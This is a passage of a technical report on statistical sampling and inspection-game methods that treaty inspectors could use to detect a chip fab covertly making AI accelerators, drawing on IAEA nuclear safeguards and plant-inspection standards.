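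When each affected lot holds a single false wafer, only the total number of wafers tested matters. In the cases shown in the other two columns, inspectors do worse if they take more wafers from fewer lots. Because the operator decides which case applies, inspectors should take one wafer per lot.

This holds for every arrangement, not just the three in the table. A single wafer from an affected lot is false with probability b/25. The chance that k wafers include a false one is at most k times that, and usually less, because some draws contain more than one false wafer. But for the same total number of wafers, inspectors who take k per lot can open only 1/k as many lots, so they can never do better than by taking one per lot.

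The design effect approximates the loss fairly well. With five wafers per lot and ten full false lots, the sample is equivalent to 2,859 independent wafers, which would have a 45 percent chance of detection, close to the true 46 percent. For 50 lots with five false wafers each, the design effect is 1.67 and the sample is equivalent to about 8,580 independent wafers, which would have an 83 percent chance instead of the true 88 percent. The figures differ because Kish's design effect describes the spread of an estimate, while detection depends only on the chance of drawing no false wafers. Inspectors should use the formula for P(miss) to size the sample.

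### Random wafers, unequal lots and the cost of opening a carrier

A plain random draw from the list of individual wafers is almost as good as taking one wafer per lot. It gives a 95 percent chance of detection however the operator arranges the false wafers, because every set of 250 wafers is equally likely to be missed. The 14,294 wafers would come from about 12,400 different lots, so most of those lots would contribute only one wafer. Taking one per lot avoids the few duplicates, which raises the chance to 97 percent when the false wafers fill whole lots.

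The plain draw is also safer if lots differ in size. The IPPC standard notes that cluster sampling is simpler to evaluate and more reliable when clusters are of equal size. If half of the illustrative fab's wafers travelled in lots of five, there would be 24,000 full lots and 120,000 small ones. If inspectors then gave every lot the same chance of selection, 14,294 draws would reach about one full lot in ten, and the chance of catching at least one of ten full false lots would fall from 97 to 65 percent. Inspectors can prevent this by making each lot's chance of selection proportional to its number of wafers.

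If inspectors took one wafer from each of the 48,000 lots, they would be certain to catch a full false lot and would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 74 false wafers, each in a different lot. Those 74 wafers correspond to 2,960 accelerators. If the goal quantity were lower than that, inspectors would need a second wafer from at least some lots.

Other fields often sample many members from each cluster because reaching a cluster is expensive. For household surveys, Aliaga and Ren (2006) explain that the best number per cluster depends on the intracluster correlation and on the cost of adding a cluster relative to that of one more interview. Casey-Bryars, Tratalos and colleagues (2025), in *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*, planned how to look for a cattle disease within 20 kilometres of a first case while visiting as few farms as possible.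 They assumed that 5 percent of herds would be infected and that 30 percent of the animals in each of those herds would be sick. Their plan takes nine animals from each of 62 herds, or 558 in all. Testing one animal per farm would take only about 200 animals but would require about 200 farm visits.

In a fab, by contrast, testing another wafer is a greater burden than opening another lot. The laboratory destroys a wafer worth thousands of dollars, whereas a blood sample does a cow little harm, and opening one more carrier takes minutes if inspectors are already at the gate. If the operator objects to the number of lots opened, inspectors can reduce it to 12,426 and take a second wafer from 1,868 of them. The total is still 14,294 wafers, and the chance of detection is 95 percent for all three arrangements in the table. Opening fewer than 12,426 lots would reduce the chance of detecting full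 false lots, however many wafers inspectors took from each lot.

The livestock case also shows the danger of ignoring clusters. Casey-Bryars and colleagues report a French case study which found that surveillance designed only around the overall share of infected animals may have missed bluetongue that was present between 2013 and 2015. The French programme later accounted for herds. English surveillance did so by converting its target from 5 percent of all animals being infected to 10 percent being infected in half of the herds.

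### How many dies to take from a wafer

On most current lithography machines, the field printed in one exposure measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. An H100's die takes up a whole field, while a field of phone processors might hold eight copies of a 100-square-millimetre die. Because the machine normally prints the same field across the wafer, one complete field shows every design on it. Fields cut off by the wafer's edge may lack one of the designs.

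If all the dies in a field are copies, a single die is enough. One die is not enough on a shared-mask wafer, where each field holds several designs side by side. Chipmakers use these wafers to let small customers split the cost of a set of masks, or to try out several prototypes at once. An operator could use the same arrangement to print an accelerator next to a permitted chip. A die as large as the H100's leaves no room in the field for another die, but if an accelerator were divided into smaller dies, those would fit.

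Suppose a field has eight positions and one of them holds an accelerator piece. A die taken at random has a one in eight chance of being that piece, and inspectors would need more than 20 random dies for a 95 percent chance of including one. If they take all eight dies from one complete field, they are certain to include it. On a shared-mask wafer, inspectors should therefore take one die from each position in the field. They should count the field's positions by examining the wafer itself, since an operator hiding a design would not list it.

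The operator could also change masks partway across a wafer, so that some fields hold accelerators and others hold phone processors. One field would then not reveal everything on that wafer, but the overall chance of detection would stay at about 95 percent if inspectors chose the field at random. For example, if accelerators filled half the fields, the operator would need 500 false wafers instead of 250, and inspectors would recognise each one half as often. But if inspectors always took the centre field, the operator could print phone processors there and accelerators everywhere else.

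Taking more dies from a selected wafer costs little because the operator has already lost the wafer. Before cutting it up, technicians can photograph the whole wafer through a microscope and compare the fields. Chipmakers already compare neighbouring dies in this way to find defects. The photographs show mainly the uppermost layers, so inspectors can use them to find an unusual field but still need to tear down a randomly chosen one.

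Testing extra dies can also compensate for an unreliable test. If a test detects 80 percent of false wafers and its errors are independent, testing two dies from each wafer raises that to 96 percent and cuts the sample from 17,868 wafers a year to 14,890. A second die is useful mainly when errors are likely to be accidental, such as damage while technicians strip the layers. It does not help against a disguise built into the mask, because both dies share it.

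### How plant inspectors handle clustered pests

Plant-health inspectors have long had to deal with clustering, since pests that infest one corner of a field often end up in the same few boxes. The IPPC standard, known as ISPM 31, says that inspectors should ideally calculate the sample for clustered pests with the beta-binomial distribution. This model lets the infested share vary from box to box. The average share is p, and a number θ measures how uneven the boxes are. If inspectors examine all n units in each of m boxes, the chance of finding no infested unit is approximately

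P(miss) ≈ (1 + nθ)^(−mp/θ)

Solving for the number of boxes, with β again as the accepted chance of a miss, gives

m = −θ ln β / (p ln(1 + nθ))

The North American Plant Protection Organization's manual *Risk Based Sampling* gives θ = ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the intracluster correlation. It also lists measured values, from 0.016 to 0.090 for a fungus in grapevines and from 0.0056 to 0.123 for a virus in tobacco.

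Inspectors can apply the formula to a fab by treating each lot as a box of 25 wafers. With 250 false wafers and no clustering, they need to test about 575 whole lots for a 95 percent chance of detection. If false wafers clustered as strongly as the virus in the worst tobacco fields, inspectors would need to test 1,259 lots, or 31,475 wafers.

A cheating operator can cluster its false wafers far more than a plant disease does, and then the formula gives too small a sample. For 50 lots with five false wafers each, θ is about 0.2 and the formula gives 1,606 lots, while the exact method from earlier gives 2,792. The beta-binomial model assumes a smooth mixture in which many affected lots hold only one or two false wafers, so it implies more affected lots than the 50 the operator used. For ten full lots, ρ is 1 and θ is infinite, which the standard does not allow for. Inspectors would need to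 sample 12,426 lots in that case.

Plant inspectors have trouble with the model too, because they rarely know θ. The IPPC standard says that this may make the method impractical, but that clustering usually has little effect on the sample size. NAPPO simulated shipments with 600 inspected units each to test how well inspectors could estimate the correlation from past results. One shipment was far too few, and a reasonably precise estimate took more than 30 or 40. A fab inspectorate would have no such record unless it had already detected cheating many times. It could not borrow a figure from elsewhere either. The United Nations' *Household Sample Surveys in Developing and Transition Countries* cautions survey designers against simply importing a design effect from a previous survey, and in a fab the operator can change the clustering at will.

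While governments were negotiating the standard, Japan argued in IPPC's *Comments on draft standards* (2008) that the usual formulas hold however the pests are distributed, provided inspectors draw individual units at random from the whole shipment. It called the beta-binomial method impractical and asked for it to be left out. The final text kept the method in an appendix for reference, and still says that clustering always lowers the chance of finding an infestation. Japan is right about units drawn individually at random, and NAPPO agrees. The standard's warning is correct when inspectors open a few boxes and examine everything inside. NAPPO adds that inspectors who choose boxes at random and take one unit from each need no larger a sample than if the pests were not clustered. Fab inspectors who take one wafer per lot therefore don't need an estimate of θ.

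## How a cheating operator would place false wafers

An operator who learns how inspectors draw their sample can put the false wafers where the sample is least likely to reach them. Inspectors can work this out beforehand and choose a plan that leaves no good place to hide them. Mathematicians call this an inspection game, in which inspectors with limited resources check whether another party is keeping to agreed rules, and that party, if it cheats, plans around the inspections. According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), research on these games began around 1961 with proposals for inspecting a nuclear test ban. It turned to nuclear material accounts after 1968 and, starting in 1985, to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

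### A game to solve by hand

Suppose a small plant has 10 wafers in stratum A and 20 in stratum B. The operator has to hide one false wafer in one of the strata, and inspectors can test six wafers. The inspectors want to raise the chance of detection, and the operator wants to lower it. This is a zero-sum game with the chance of detection as its payoff, because any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

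Assume at first that inspectors have to make all six tests in the same stratum. Their chance of detection is then:

| | False wafer in A | False wafer in B |
|---|---|---|
| Six tests in A | 60% | 0% |
| Six tests in B | 0% | 30% |

If inspectors always test A, the operator uses B and escapes every time. If they always test B, it uses A. Inspectors do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability that they test A. They catch a false wafer in A with probability 0.6p and one in B with probability 0.3(1 − p). The operator will use whichever stratum is safer, so inspectors should make the two equal:

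0.6p = 0.3(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3

The chance of detection is now 20 percent wherever the wafer is. The operator can likewise hide the wafer in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3, which gives inspectors a 20 percent chance of finding it whichever stratum they test. Neither side can improve its result by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The inspectors' strategy is also called minimax, because it minimises the operator's maximum chance of escape.

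Inspectors who can divide their tests between the strata don't have to guess which one holds the false wafer. Two tests in A and four in B also give a 20 percent chance of finding it, whichever stratum it is in. Inspectors cannot do better, because the operator's mixed strategy makes each of the 30 wafers equally likely to be the false one, so six tests find it with probability 6/30 however inspectors divide them.

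### The minimax allocation

In a real plant, some items contribute more to the cheat's goal than others. The IAEA manual solves this larger game for a plant with several strata. Let stratum k have N_k items with average content x_k, let S be the total content of all the strata, and let M be the goal quantity. In the minimax solution, each stratum's share of the tests equals its share of the total content:

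n_k = n × N_k x_k / S

The total number of tests, n, has to satisfy

β = (1 − M/S)^n

The second formula applies to a cheat who falsifies the same fraction, M/S, of every stratum. Each test has an M/S chance of hitting a false item, and the cheat escapes only if all n tests miss.

The uranium fuel plant with seven strata holds 502,400 kilograms, and the goal is 1,500 kilograms, or 0.3 percent of that. Inspectors need about 1,002 tests before rounding. The first stratum gets 479 of them, compared with 470 under the simpler formula, which sizes each sample as if the whole goal were in that stratum. The second gets 477 instead of 475, and the other five samples do not change.

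The two methods agree because both reduce to the same approximation. For a small number a, ln(1 − a) is almost equal to −a, so the minimax total is about −S ln β/M, and the sample in each stratum is

n_k ≈ −N_k x_k ln β / M

The simpler formula, N_k(1 − β^(x_k/M)), gives the same expression when x_k is much smaller than M, so inspectors who use it are already very close to the minimax strategy. In the earlier example with two process flows, the minimax strategy requires 4,313 tests on the advanced flow and 1,438 on the older one, only 26 more in total than the simpler formula.

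According to the manual, differences in testing cost between strata do not affect the sampling plan once the parties have fixed M and β. If inspectors saved money by testing less in an expensive stratum, a cheating operator would put the false wafers there. So even if a fab operator objects that one product's wafers are worth far more than another's, that is no reason to sample them at a lower rate.

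### A few large falsifications or many small ones

So far we have assumed that the cheat falsifies each chosen item completely. At the manual's fuel plant, this takes 75 false items, and inspectors need 470 tests. If the cheat took only a fifth of the material in each item, it would have to falsify 375 items, and inspectors would need 96 tests with an instrument that reliably detects a loss of a fifth.

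A cheating operator may still prefer small falsifications if measurement error hides them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this choice as a game of data verification. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, worked through it with data from a German plant that made fuel from highly enriched uranium. In their game, the operator reports a measured quantity for every item. Inspectors remeasure a sample, scale up the differences to the whole inventory, and raise an alarm if the total is too large. The operator can take a little from every item, or larger amounts from some items and nothing from the rest.

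Avenhaus and colleagues found that the operator should falsify every item slightly if the chance of detection is below 50 percent, and falsify only some items, each by a larger amount, if it is above 50 percent. Both strategies shift the inspectors' average result by the same amount, but falsifying only some items makes the result vary more, because it also depends on which items the inspectors draw. If the average result would trigger the alarm, this extra variation helps the operator, because a lucky sample could bring the result below the threshold. If the average result is already below the threshold, the variation is more likely to hurt the operator than to help.

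At the German plant, inspectors with non-destructive instruments would need about 1,230 minutes of measuring to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 35 kilograms of uranium-235 if the operator took a little from every item, and 1,860 minutes if it took larger amounts from half the items. Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991), in *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, proved that adding up the differences is the best test when the total falsification is low. Numerical evidence suggested that it was no longer the best when the total was high and inspectors checked two items out of three.

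A die either is an accelerator or isn't, so an operator who mislabels products has good reason to falsify a few wafers completely. Small falsifications are better suited to declared quantities. If the fab also makes permitted accelerators, the operator could report 39 good dies instead of 40 on each of 10,000 wafers and keep the 10,000 unreported accelerators. Inspectors who checked only the type of chip on each wafer would find nothing wrong.

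### Whole lots, scattered wafers and shared wafers

The manual says that the minimax calculation also gives the cheat's best strategy, but that this is of no interest to the inspector. At a fab the strategy is worth working out, because where the operator places false wafers affects how much evidence it leaves outside the sample.

The operator needs accelerator masks for any placement. An operator that makes some accelerators legally may already have them, and any other must obtain a set in secret. The placements differ in how often a lithography machine has to change masks in the middle of a lot. The table assumes 60 lithography passes per wafer, no masks shared between the two products, and an operator that processes the wafers in the order that needs the fewest mask changes.

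| Placement | False wafers | Lots affected | Extra mask changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lots | 250 | 10 | 0 |
| Five wafers per lot | 250 | 50 | 3,000 |
| One wafer per lot | 250 | 250 | 15,000 |
| Half of each wafer, by changing masks | 500 | 20 | 30,000 |
| Half of each field, on shared masks | 500 | 20 | 0 |

False wafers are easiest for the operator to run as whole lots. The machines process all 25 wafers in a lot alike, using the accelerator's recipe under a false product name, and the operator has to falsify the records of only ten lots.

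Scattering the wafers is much more work. Putting one false wafer in each of 250 lots causes 15,000 extra mask changes, which independent counters on the lithography machines could record. Lots visit these machines 2.88 million times a year, so that is about one extra change for every 190 visits. The false wafers may also need different etching and deposition settings. The operator could split each lot and merge it again later, but would then have to explain or delete the records of hundreds of splits.

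If inspectors take one wafer per lot, this extra work raises the operator's chance of escape only from about 3 percent to 5 percent. Scattering may also require more people to know about the programme. If each of them has a 1 percent chance of telling the inspectors within the year, scattering stops being worthwhile once it involves 54 more people. A plant that runs day and night could easily need that many if staff had to switch masks by hand. In a highly automated fab, a few programmers might be enough, so inspectors should not count on a leak.

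Shared masks avoid the extra mask changes, but the operator needs a new mask set that combines both products and must divide the accelerator into pieces small enough to fit beside the permitted chip. The packaging plant then has to separate two kinds of die from every wafer. The number of false wafers also doubles to 500, which raises the chance of detection from 95 to more than 99 percent if inspectors examine a full field on each sampled wafer. Changing masks partway across each wafer avoids the new mask set, but takes more mask changes than any other placement in the table.

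An operator facing a well-designed sample would therefore most likely falsify whole lots. That choice would be even better if inspectors sampled whole lots for convenience, because the easiest placement would then have an 89 percent chance of escaping detection. Inspectors can use this reasoning to decide which records to search first, for example by looking for complete lots with strange electrical test data. They should not shift the random sample towards whole lots, because the operator could respond by scattering the false wafers across many lots.

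### Announcing the plan to deter cheating

In the games so far, the operator always cheats and chooses only where. Whether it cheats at all depends on what it could gain or lose. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, introduces this question with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger can pay the fare or risk a fine. The two choices cost the same on average if the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 euros, that is one check for every 20 trips.

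If inspectors check slightly more often than this, and passengers know it, nobody gains by dodging the fare. But the checks will then find no one, so the transport company will be tempted to save money by checking less, and passengers who expect this will start dodging again. The company can avoid this only by committing to a rate of checks and keeping to it.

The same reasoning puts the earlier comparison of a state's gains and penalties into a formula. Let G be what the state gains if it cheats undetected, L what it loses if inspectors catch it, and P the probability of detection. Staying honest is worth zero, and cheating is worth (1 − P)G − PL on average. A state that compares the two will stay honest if

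P > G / (G + L)

If the gain is three times the loss, P has to be above 75 percent. At the illustrative fab, inspectors would reach this by sampling 6,636 wafers a year, less than half the number needed for 95 percent. If the gain is 30 times the loss, P has to be almost 97 percent, which takes 16,371 wafers a year.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less attractive. If an honest state faces a false alarm with probability α, and each one costs it F, the condition becomes

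P > (G + αF) / (G + L)

With a false alarm probability of 1 percent, the difference is negligible. But suppose false alarms occur in 40 percent of years, and each causes half the loss that being caught does. If the gain is again three times the loss from being caught, P has to exceed 80 percent instead of 75.

If inspectors were certain that a state was honest, they would prefer not to inspect it, since an inspection could only produce a false alarm. The state could then cheat safely. Avenhaus shows that when inspectors are free to skip inspections, the game has no equilibrium in which the state is always honest. He then changes the rules so that inspectors always inspect and credibly announce their false alarm probability in advance. In this version, which game theorists call inspector leadership, they can choose a probability that keeps the state honest in equilibrium.

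Nuclear safeguards already work partly this way. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that inspectors tell the operator their procedures beforehand, and concludes that under reasonable assumptions the operator then complies. For a fab, the treaty could publish the strata, the sample sizes, the criteria for failing a wafer and the consequences of a confirmed violation. It should also guarantee the inspectors' budget, because years of clean results would tempt governments to cut it.

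The inspectors must still keep secret which wafers they will test. In the 30-wafer example, they can announce that they will test two wafers from A and four from B, and the operator still faces a 20 percent risk of detection wherever it hides the false wafer. If they announce which six they will test, the risk falls to zero. Ticket inspectors in Munich seem to have had a similar problem. The city's treasurer complained in 1997 that they brought in only about half of what they cost, and Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised them before they could start checking.

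### Unknown capabilities and unknown motives

Each side may know little about the other's resources. McCann and Dahan model this situation in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*. An inspector has tools of different quality, a smuggler has goods of different value, and each knows only the probabilities of what the other might have. The smuggler spreads the goods over locations with limited space, and the inspector assigns at most one tool to each location. The inspector wants to maximise the expected value of the goods it finds.

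In the model's equilibrium, neither side's strategy depends on how good the inspector's tools are, so the inspector gains nothing by hiding their quality. This suggests that a chip inspectorate could publish the accuracy of its laboratory tests. But the model assumes that the chance of detection depends only on the tool, whereas a chip designer who knew exactly how the laboratory identified an accelerator might be able to disguise one. Inspectors should therefore publish the error rate without explaining how to cause errors. The model also differs from treaty inspection in that its inspector gains from every additional find, while under a zero-acceptance plan the first false wafer matters most.

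By contrast, information about the cheat was valuable in McCann and Dahan's case study of drug smuggling through seaports. They found that reducing uncertainty about the size of shipments could raise the value of drugs seized by up to $20.04 million a year in California and $7.38 million in Florida. For a fab, a credible report that a state wanted 2,000 accelerators instead of 10,000 would matter similarly, because inspectors would have to look for 50 wafers instead of 250.

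Some officials and political scientists object to the approach because it assumes that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that inspectors must compare honesty with cheating to show that honesty is a state's best choice. A more serious objection is that governments do not behave like players who maximise a known payoff. Leaders disagree with one another, misjudge risks and may accept almost any consequence for a lead in AI, and no inspector can measure G or L.

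In his foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the game theorist Akira Okada explains that in a zero-sum game that assumes cheating, the best strategies depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Political values matter only in judging whether inspections will deter cheating. The minimax sample therefore requires no estimate of what a government wants. If the test works and the draw is random, inspectors have at least a 95 percent chance of catching 250 false wafers, regardless of how or why the operator placed them.

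With this reply, the deterrence condition still depends on G and L, but governments can see more easily what they are assuming. If they accept a 75 percent chance of detection, for example, they are assuming that no state values 10,000 hidden accelerators at more than three times the penalty for being caught.

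## Measuring small falsifications in declared production figures

An operator that makes permitted accelerators can understate its yield and keep the surplus dies, and inspectors who check only the type of chip will not notice. Suppose the illustrative fab makes 20,000 permitted accelerator wafers a year, each with 63 candidate dies, of which 40 work on average. If the operator hides one good die from every second wafer, it reports an average of 39.5 and declares 790,000 good dies a year instead of 800,000. The other 10,000 accelerators appear in no record.

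To catch small falsifications, inspectors have to count the good dies and analyse how far the counts differ from the declared ones. This method, called variables sampling, can require far fewer wafers than pass-or-fail testing, but it depends much more on how accurately inspectors can measure.

### A balance for good dies

The earlier balance of wafers started, shipped, scrapped and still on the floor doesn't help here, because no wafer is missing. Inspectors need a second balance:

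good dies made = good dies shipped + good dies scrapped + increase in stock

When such a balance fails to close, nuclear inspectors call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF. The IAEA's glossary defines it as the opening stock plus everything added, minus everything removed and the closing stock. In a plant that handles only countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an explanation. A plant that processes powders or liquids always has some MUF, because no measurement is perfect. The glossary's expected uncertainty is 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication and 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing.

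Inspectors can count wafers and dies, but good dies are harder to verify because only an electrical test shows which dies work, and two tests may disagree. If the die balance were as uncertain as a reprocessing plant's, the uncertainty would be 8,000 dies. With a 5 percent false alarm probability, inspectors would then detect a gap of 10,000 dies only 35 percent of the time. If the uncertainty were 0.3 percent, they would almost always detect it.

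A careful operator would leave no gap, however, by understating the good dies made or overstating the good dies scrapped. The IAEA calls entries that suit the second method "MUF tuners". They include discards, waste and corrections to the accounts, which an operator can adjust until the balance closes if nobody verifies them. In chipmaking, packaging losses would suit this purpose well. By the Epoch AI estimates cited earlier, mature packaging ruins 1 to 5 percent of dies, or 8,000 to 40,000 of the fab's 800,000, so an operator could pass off 10,000 invented losses as the result of a bad year. The operator should therefore have to keep failed assemblies, as with scrapped wafers, until inspectors have had a chance to examine them.

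### What D and MUF − D detect

If the operator has falsified the records, inspectors can find out only by measuring for themselves. They draw n of the N wafers at random, count the good dies on each, and subtract their count I from the operator's count O. The difference statistic, D, scales the average difference up to the whole list:

D = N × (sum of O − I over the sample) / n

In the example, the average difference is −0.5 die, so D is about −10,000. For outputs such as scrap, inspectors reverse the sign, so that a negative D always points to hidden dies.

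MUF detects dies missing from the books, and D detects incorrect entries in the books. An operator can hide some dies each way, so inspectors also calculate MUF − D. The glossary calls this the inspector's estimate of MUF because it is MUF calculated from the inspectors' measurements instead of the operator's. The table shows four ways to hide 10,000 dies, assuming no measurement errors and no stock at the start or end of the year.

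| Method | Good dies declared | Shipped | Declared scrapped | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a gap in the books | 800,000 | 790,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Understate yield | 790,000 | 790,000 | 0 | 0 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overstate scrap | 800,000 | 790,000 | 10,000 | 0 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Understate yield by half as much | 795,000 | 790,000 | 0 | 5,000 | −5,000 | 10,000 |

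The IAEA's statistics manual describes five similar schemes for removing 100 units of nuclear material, and MUF − D is 100 in each. According to the manual, a single test of MUF − D is better than separate tests of MUF and D because it is more likely to detect a diversion.

MUF − D can also be the more precise figure. The operator's systematic measurement errors affect both MUF and D, so subtracting cancels them. At the manual's uranium fuel plant, the standard deviation is 212 kilograms for MUF, 293 for D and 202 for MUF − D. If the operator there hid 400 kilograms through small falsifications and left another 500 as a gap in the accounts, a test of MUF − D would have an 84 percent chance of detecting the cheating. A test of D alone would have a 32 percent chance of detecting the 400 kilograms.

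None of these figures covers wafers that the operator removes before they reach the list, so a balance of good dies means little unless the checks for unlisted wafers also work.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA's glossary distinguishes three sizes of falsification. In a gross defect, all or most of an item's declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. The same levels apply in reverse at a fab that understates its yield, because the wafer holds more good dies than the operator declared. Writing off a perfect accelerator wafer as scrap would be a gross defect. Declaring 30 good dies when there are 40 would be a partial defect, and declaring 39 would be a bias defect.

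Inspectors could test each wafer separately by comparing their count with the declared one. They need some tolerance for honest miscounts, and the IAEA's usual limit is three standard deviations of the measurement error. Bevill and colleagues give the resulting identification probability, the chance that a measurement exposes a falsified item once inspectors have selected it. Let δ be the standard deviation of the measurement as a fraction of the amount measured, and let f be the hidden amount as a fraction of the declared amount. If the operator understates the contents, the probability is

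P(identify) = 1 − Φ[(3δ − f) / ((1 + f)δ)]

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The numerator is the distance between the true content and the alarm limit. The denominator is the measurement error at the true content, which is slightly larger than at the declared content. If the operator overstates the contents, as someone cheating on nuclear safeguards usually would, 1 + f becomes 1 − f.

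Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors' counts of good dies have a standard deviation of one die in 40, so δ is 2.5 percent. The last column of the table shows how many of the 20,000 wafers inspectors would have to check for a 95 percent chance of identifying at least one falsified wafer, using the earlier formula for an imperfect pass-or-fail test.

| Good dies hidden per wafer | Wafers falsified | Identification probability | Wafers to count |
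|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.7% | 221 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 20% | 61 |
| 3 | 3,334 | 59% | 31 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 90% | 27 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 99% | 31 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100% | 60 |
| 40 (the whole wafer) | 250 | 100% | 239 |

The operator does best by falsifying either very few wafers completely, so that inspectors rarely draw one, or very many wafers slightly, so that inspectors rarely notice the falsification.

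Slight falsification shows up in the average over many wafers. Testing each wafer separately is a poor way to detect it, even though 221 counts may seem manageable. The three-sigma rule wrongly flags about one honestly declared wafer in 740, so 221 counts carry a 26 percent chance of a false alarm. Inspectors could recount every flagged wafer, but a recount that clears the honestly declared wafers would also clear most of those with one hidden die, because a difference of one die is well within the limit of three.

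### How many wafers to count

The simplest use of averages is to count the good dies on a random sample of wafers and compare the sample average with the declared average of 39.5. But yields vary from wafer to wafer even when the declaration is accurate. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 8 dies, so that 32 or 48 good dies on a wafer would be unremarkable. The average of n wafers then has a standard deviation of 8/√n.

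For a 5 percent false alarm probability, inspectors set the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above the declared average. For a 5 percent chance of a miss, the true average has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm. The hidden 0.5 die must therefore equal 3.29 standard deviations:

0.5 = 3.29 × 8/√n, which gives n = (3.29 × 8/0.5)² ≈ 2,771

This calculation assumes an unlimited list. Since the sample would be about a seventh of the 20,000 wafers, correcting for the finite list reduces the sample to 2,434 wafers, which is still a large share of a year's production.

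Inspectors do much better if they compare each wafer's count with the operator's record for the same wafer. A wafer with an unusually low yield then has a low number in both places, and the difference between them depends only on miscounting and falsification. If the difference has a standard deviation of one die at an honest fab, the calculation becomes

n = (3.29 × 1/0.5)² ≈ 44

The spread in yields no longer matters. With 44 wafers, D has a standard deviation of about 3,000 dies, and inspectors raise an alarm if D falls below about −5,000.

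Inspectors can reduce the sample by more than 98 percent in this way only if the operator declares a count for every wafer and cannot change it after learning which wafers they have drawn. If a treaty required operators to declare only average yields, inspectors would need the larger sample. The reduction is similar in nuclear inspections. At the manual's uranium fuel plant, D has a 95 percent chance of detecting 1,500 kilograms with about 40 precise measurements over all seven strata, whereas the pass-or-fail tests aimed at larger falsifications number almost 1,000.

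A sample of 44 wafers is slightly too small for this operator, because hiding a die on only half the wafers makes the differences more variable. The hidden amount is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25, and adding that to the counting variance of 1 raises the sample to 49. The IAEA's manual allows for such patterns with an inflation factor. It commonly assumes that falsification multiplies the random variance by four, which it considers a reasonable upper bound. Inspectors would then count 98 wafers.

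Franklin (1984), in *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, likewise splits the variance of D into a part from drawing only some of the items and a part from the inspectors' measurements. His result assumes nothing about why the two sets of figures differ, so inspectors can use it before they know whether the cause is fraud, clerical mistakes or miscounts.

### An error that more counting cannot remove

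Random miscounts average out over many wafers, but a systematic error affects every wafer in the same way. For example, inspectors might test dies at a slightly lower speed than the operator does and pass a few that the operator honestly rejected. If this adds 0.2 die per wafer, an honest fab appears to be hiding 4,000 dies a year, no matter how many wafers inspectors count.

Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, give the variance of D when both kinds of error are present:

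variance of D = N² × (σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the random error in each difference and σ_S that of the systematic error. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. For the illustrative fab, the hidden 0.5 die has to equal 3.29 times the square root of the bracketed expression. Even with an unlimited sample, that is possible only if σ_S is below 0.5/3.29, or about 0.15 die per wafer.

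| Systematic error (dies per wafer) | Effect over 20,000 wafers (dies) | Wafers to count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 77 |
| 0.15 | 3,000 | 1,665 |
| 0.20 | 4,000 | No sample is large enough |

With a systematic error of 0.20 die, inspectors who counted all 20,000 wafers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the falsification at the same false alarm probability.

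Nuclear inspectors have met this limit in problems of realistic size. At the manual's plant for mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, the systematic errors in D have a standard deviation of 4.9 kilograms of plutonium, while the goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms. One plan calls for 427 samples, and another for 287 samples and 653 weighings. With either plan, D has a 17.2 percent chance of detecting the loss of 5 kilograms. Adding pass-or-fail tests and using MUF − D would not solve the problem, because a cheat who left 8 kilograms as a gap in the accounts would escape detection 59 percent of the time. Inspectors cannot control the uncertainty of MUF, which depends on the operator's measurements.

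A fab inspectorate can reduce systematic error by agreeing exact test limits with the operator and by testing the same reference wafers, whose dies are in known condition, on both sides' equipment. A die should pass if it could work in any accelerator, since a secret programme would accept dies that a customer would reject. Inspectors should not use the operator's tester, because an error that both sides share cancels out of D. If the operator had rigged that tester to reject working dies, the inspectors would wrongly reject them too.

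Small falsifications become much harder to detect as legal production grows. If the fab made 200,000 accelerator wafers a year, it could hide 10,000 dies by underreporting an average of only 0.05 die per wafer. Inspectors would have to count 4,329 wafers, about a hundred times as many as before, and keep the systematic error below 0.015 die per wafer. Two testers are unlikely to agree that closely. Production of 200,000 wafers a year is realistic, because the world's annual output of roughly 5 million Blackwell-class chips would need about 250,000 wafers at 40 good dies per wafer.

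Inspectors could get round this limit by checking individual dies. A fab's testers normally record a map of which dies on a wafer passed. If the operator has to declare the map, it can hide a working die only by marking it as bad. In the original example, the operator declares 470,000 bad dies, of which 10,000 actually work. If inspectors retested 141 of these dies at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. With ten times the production they would need to retest about 1,400, so the work grows only in proportion to output.

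This turns a small falsification of a wafer into a complete falsification of a die, so pass-or-fail sampling works again. But it assumes that an honestly rejected die never passes a second test. If 1 percent of honestly rejected dies did pass, 141 retests at an honest fab would turn up at least one working die 76 percent of the time. Inspectors would then have to find out why each working die had failed the first time, or compare the number of working dies with the number they would expect from an honest fab.

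### Uncertain estimates of the error

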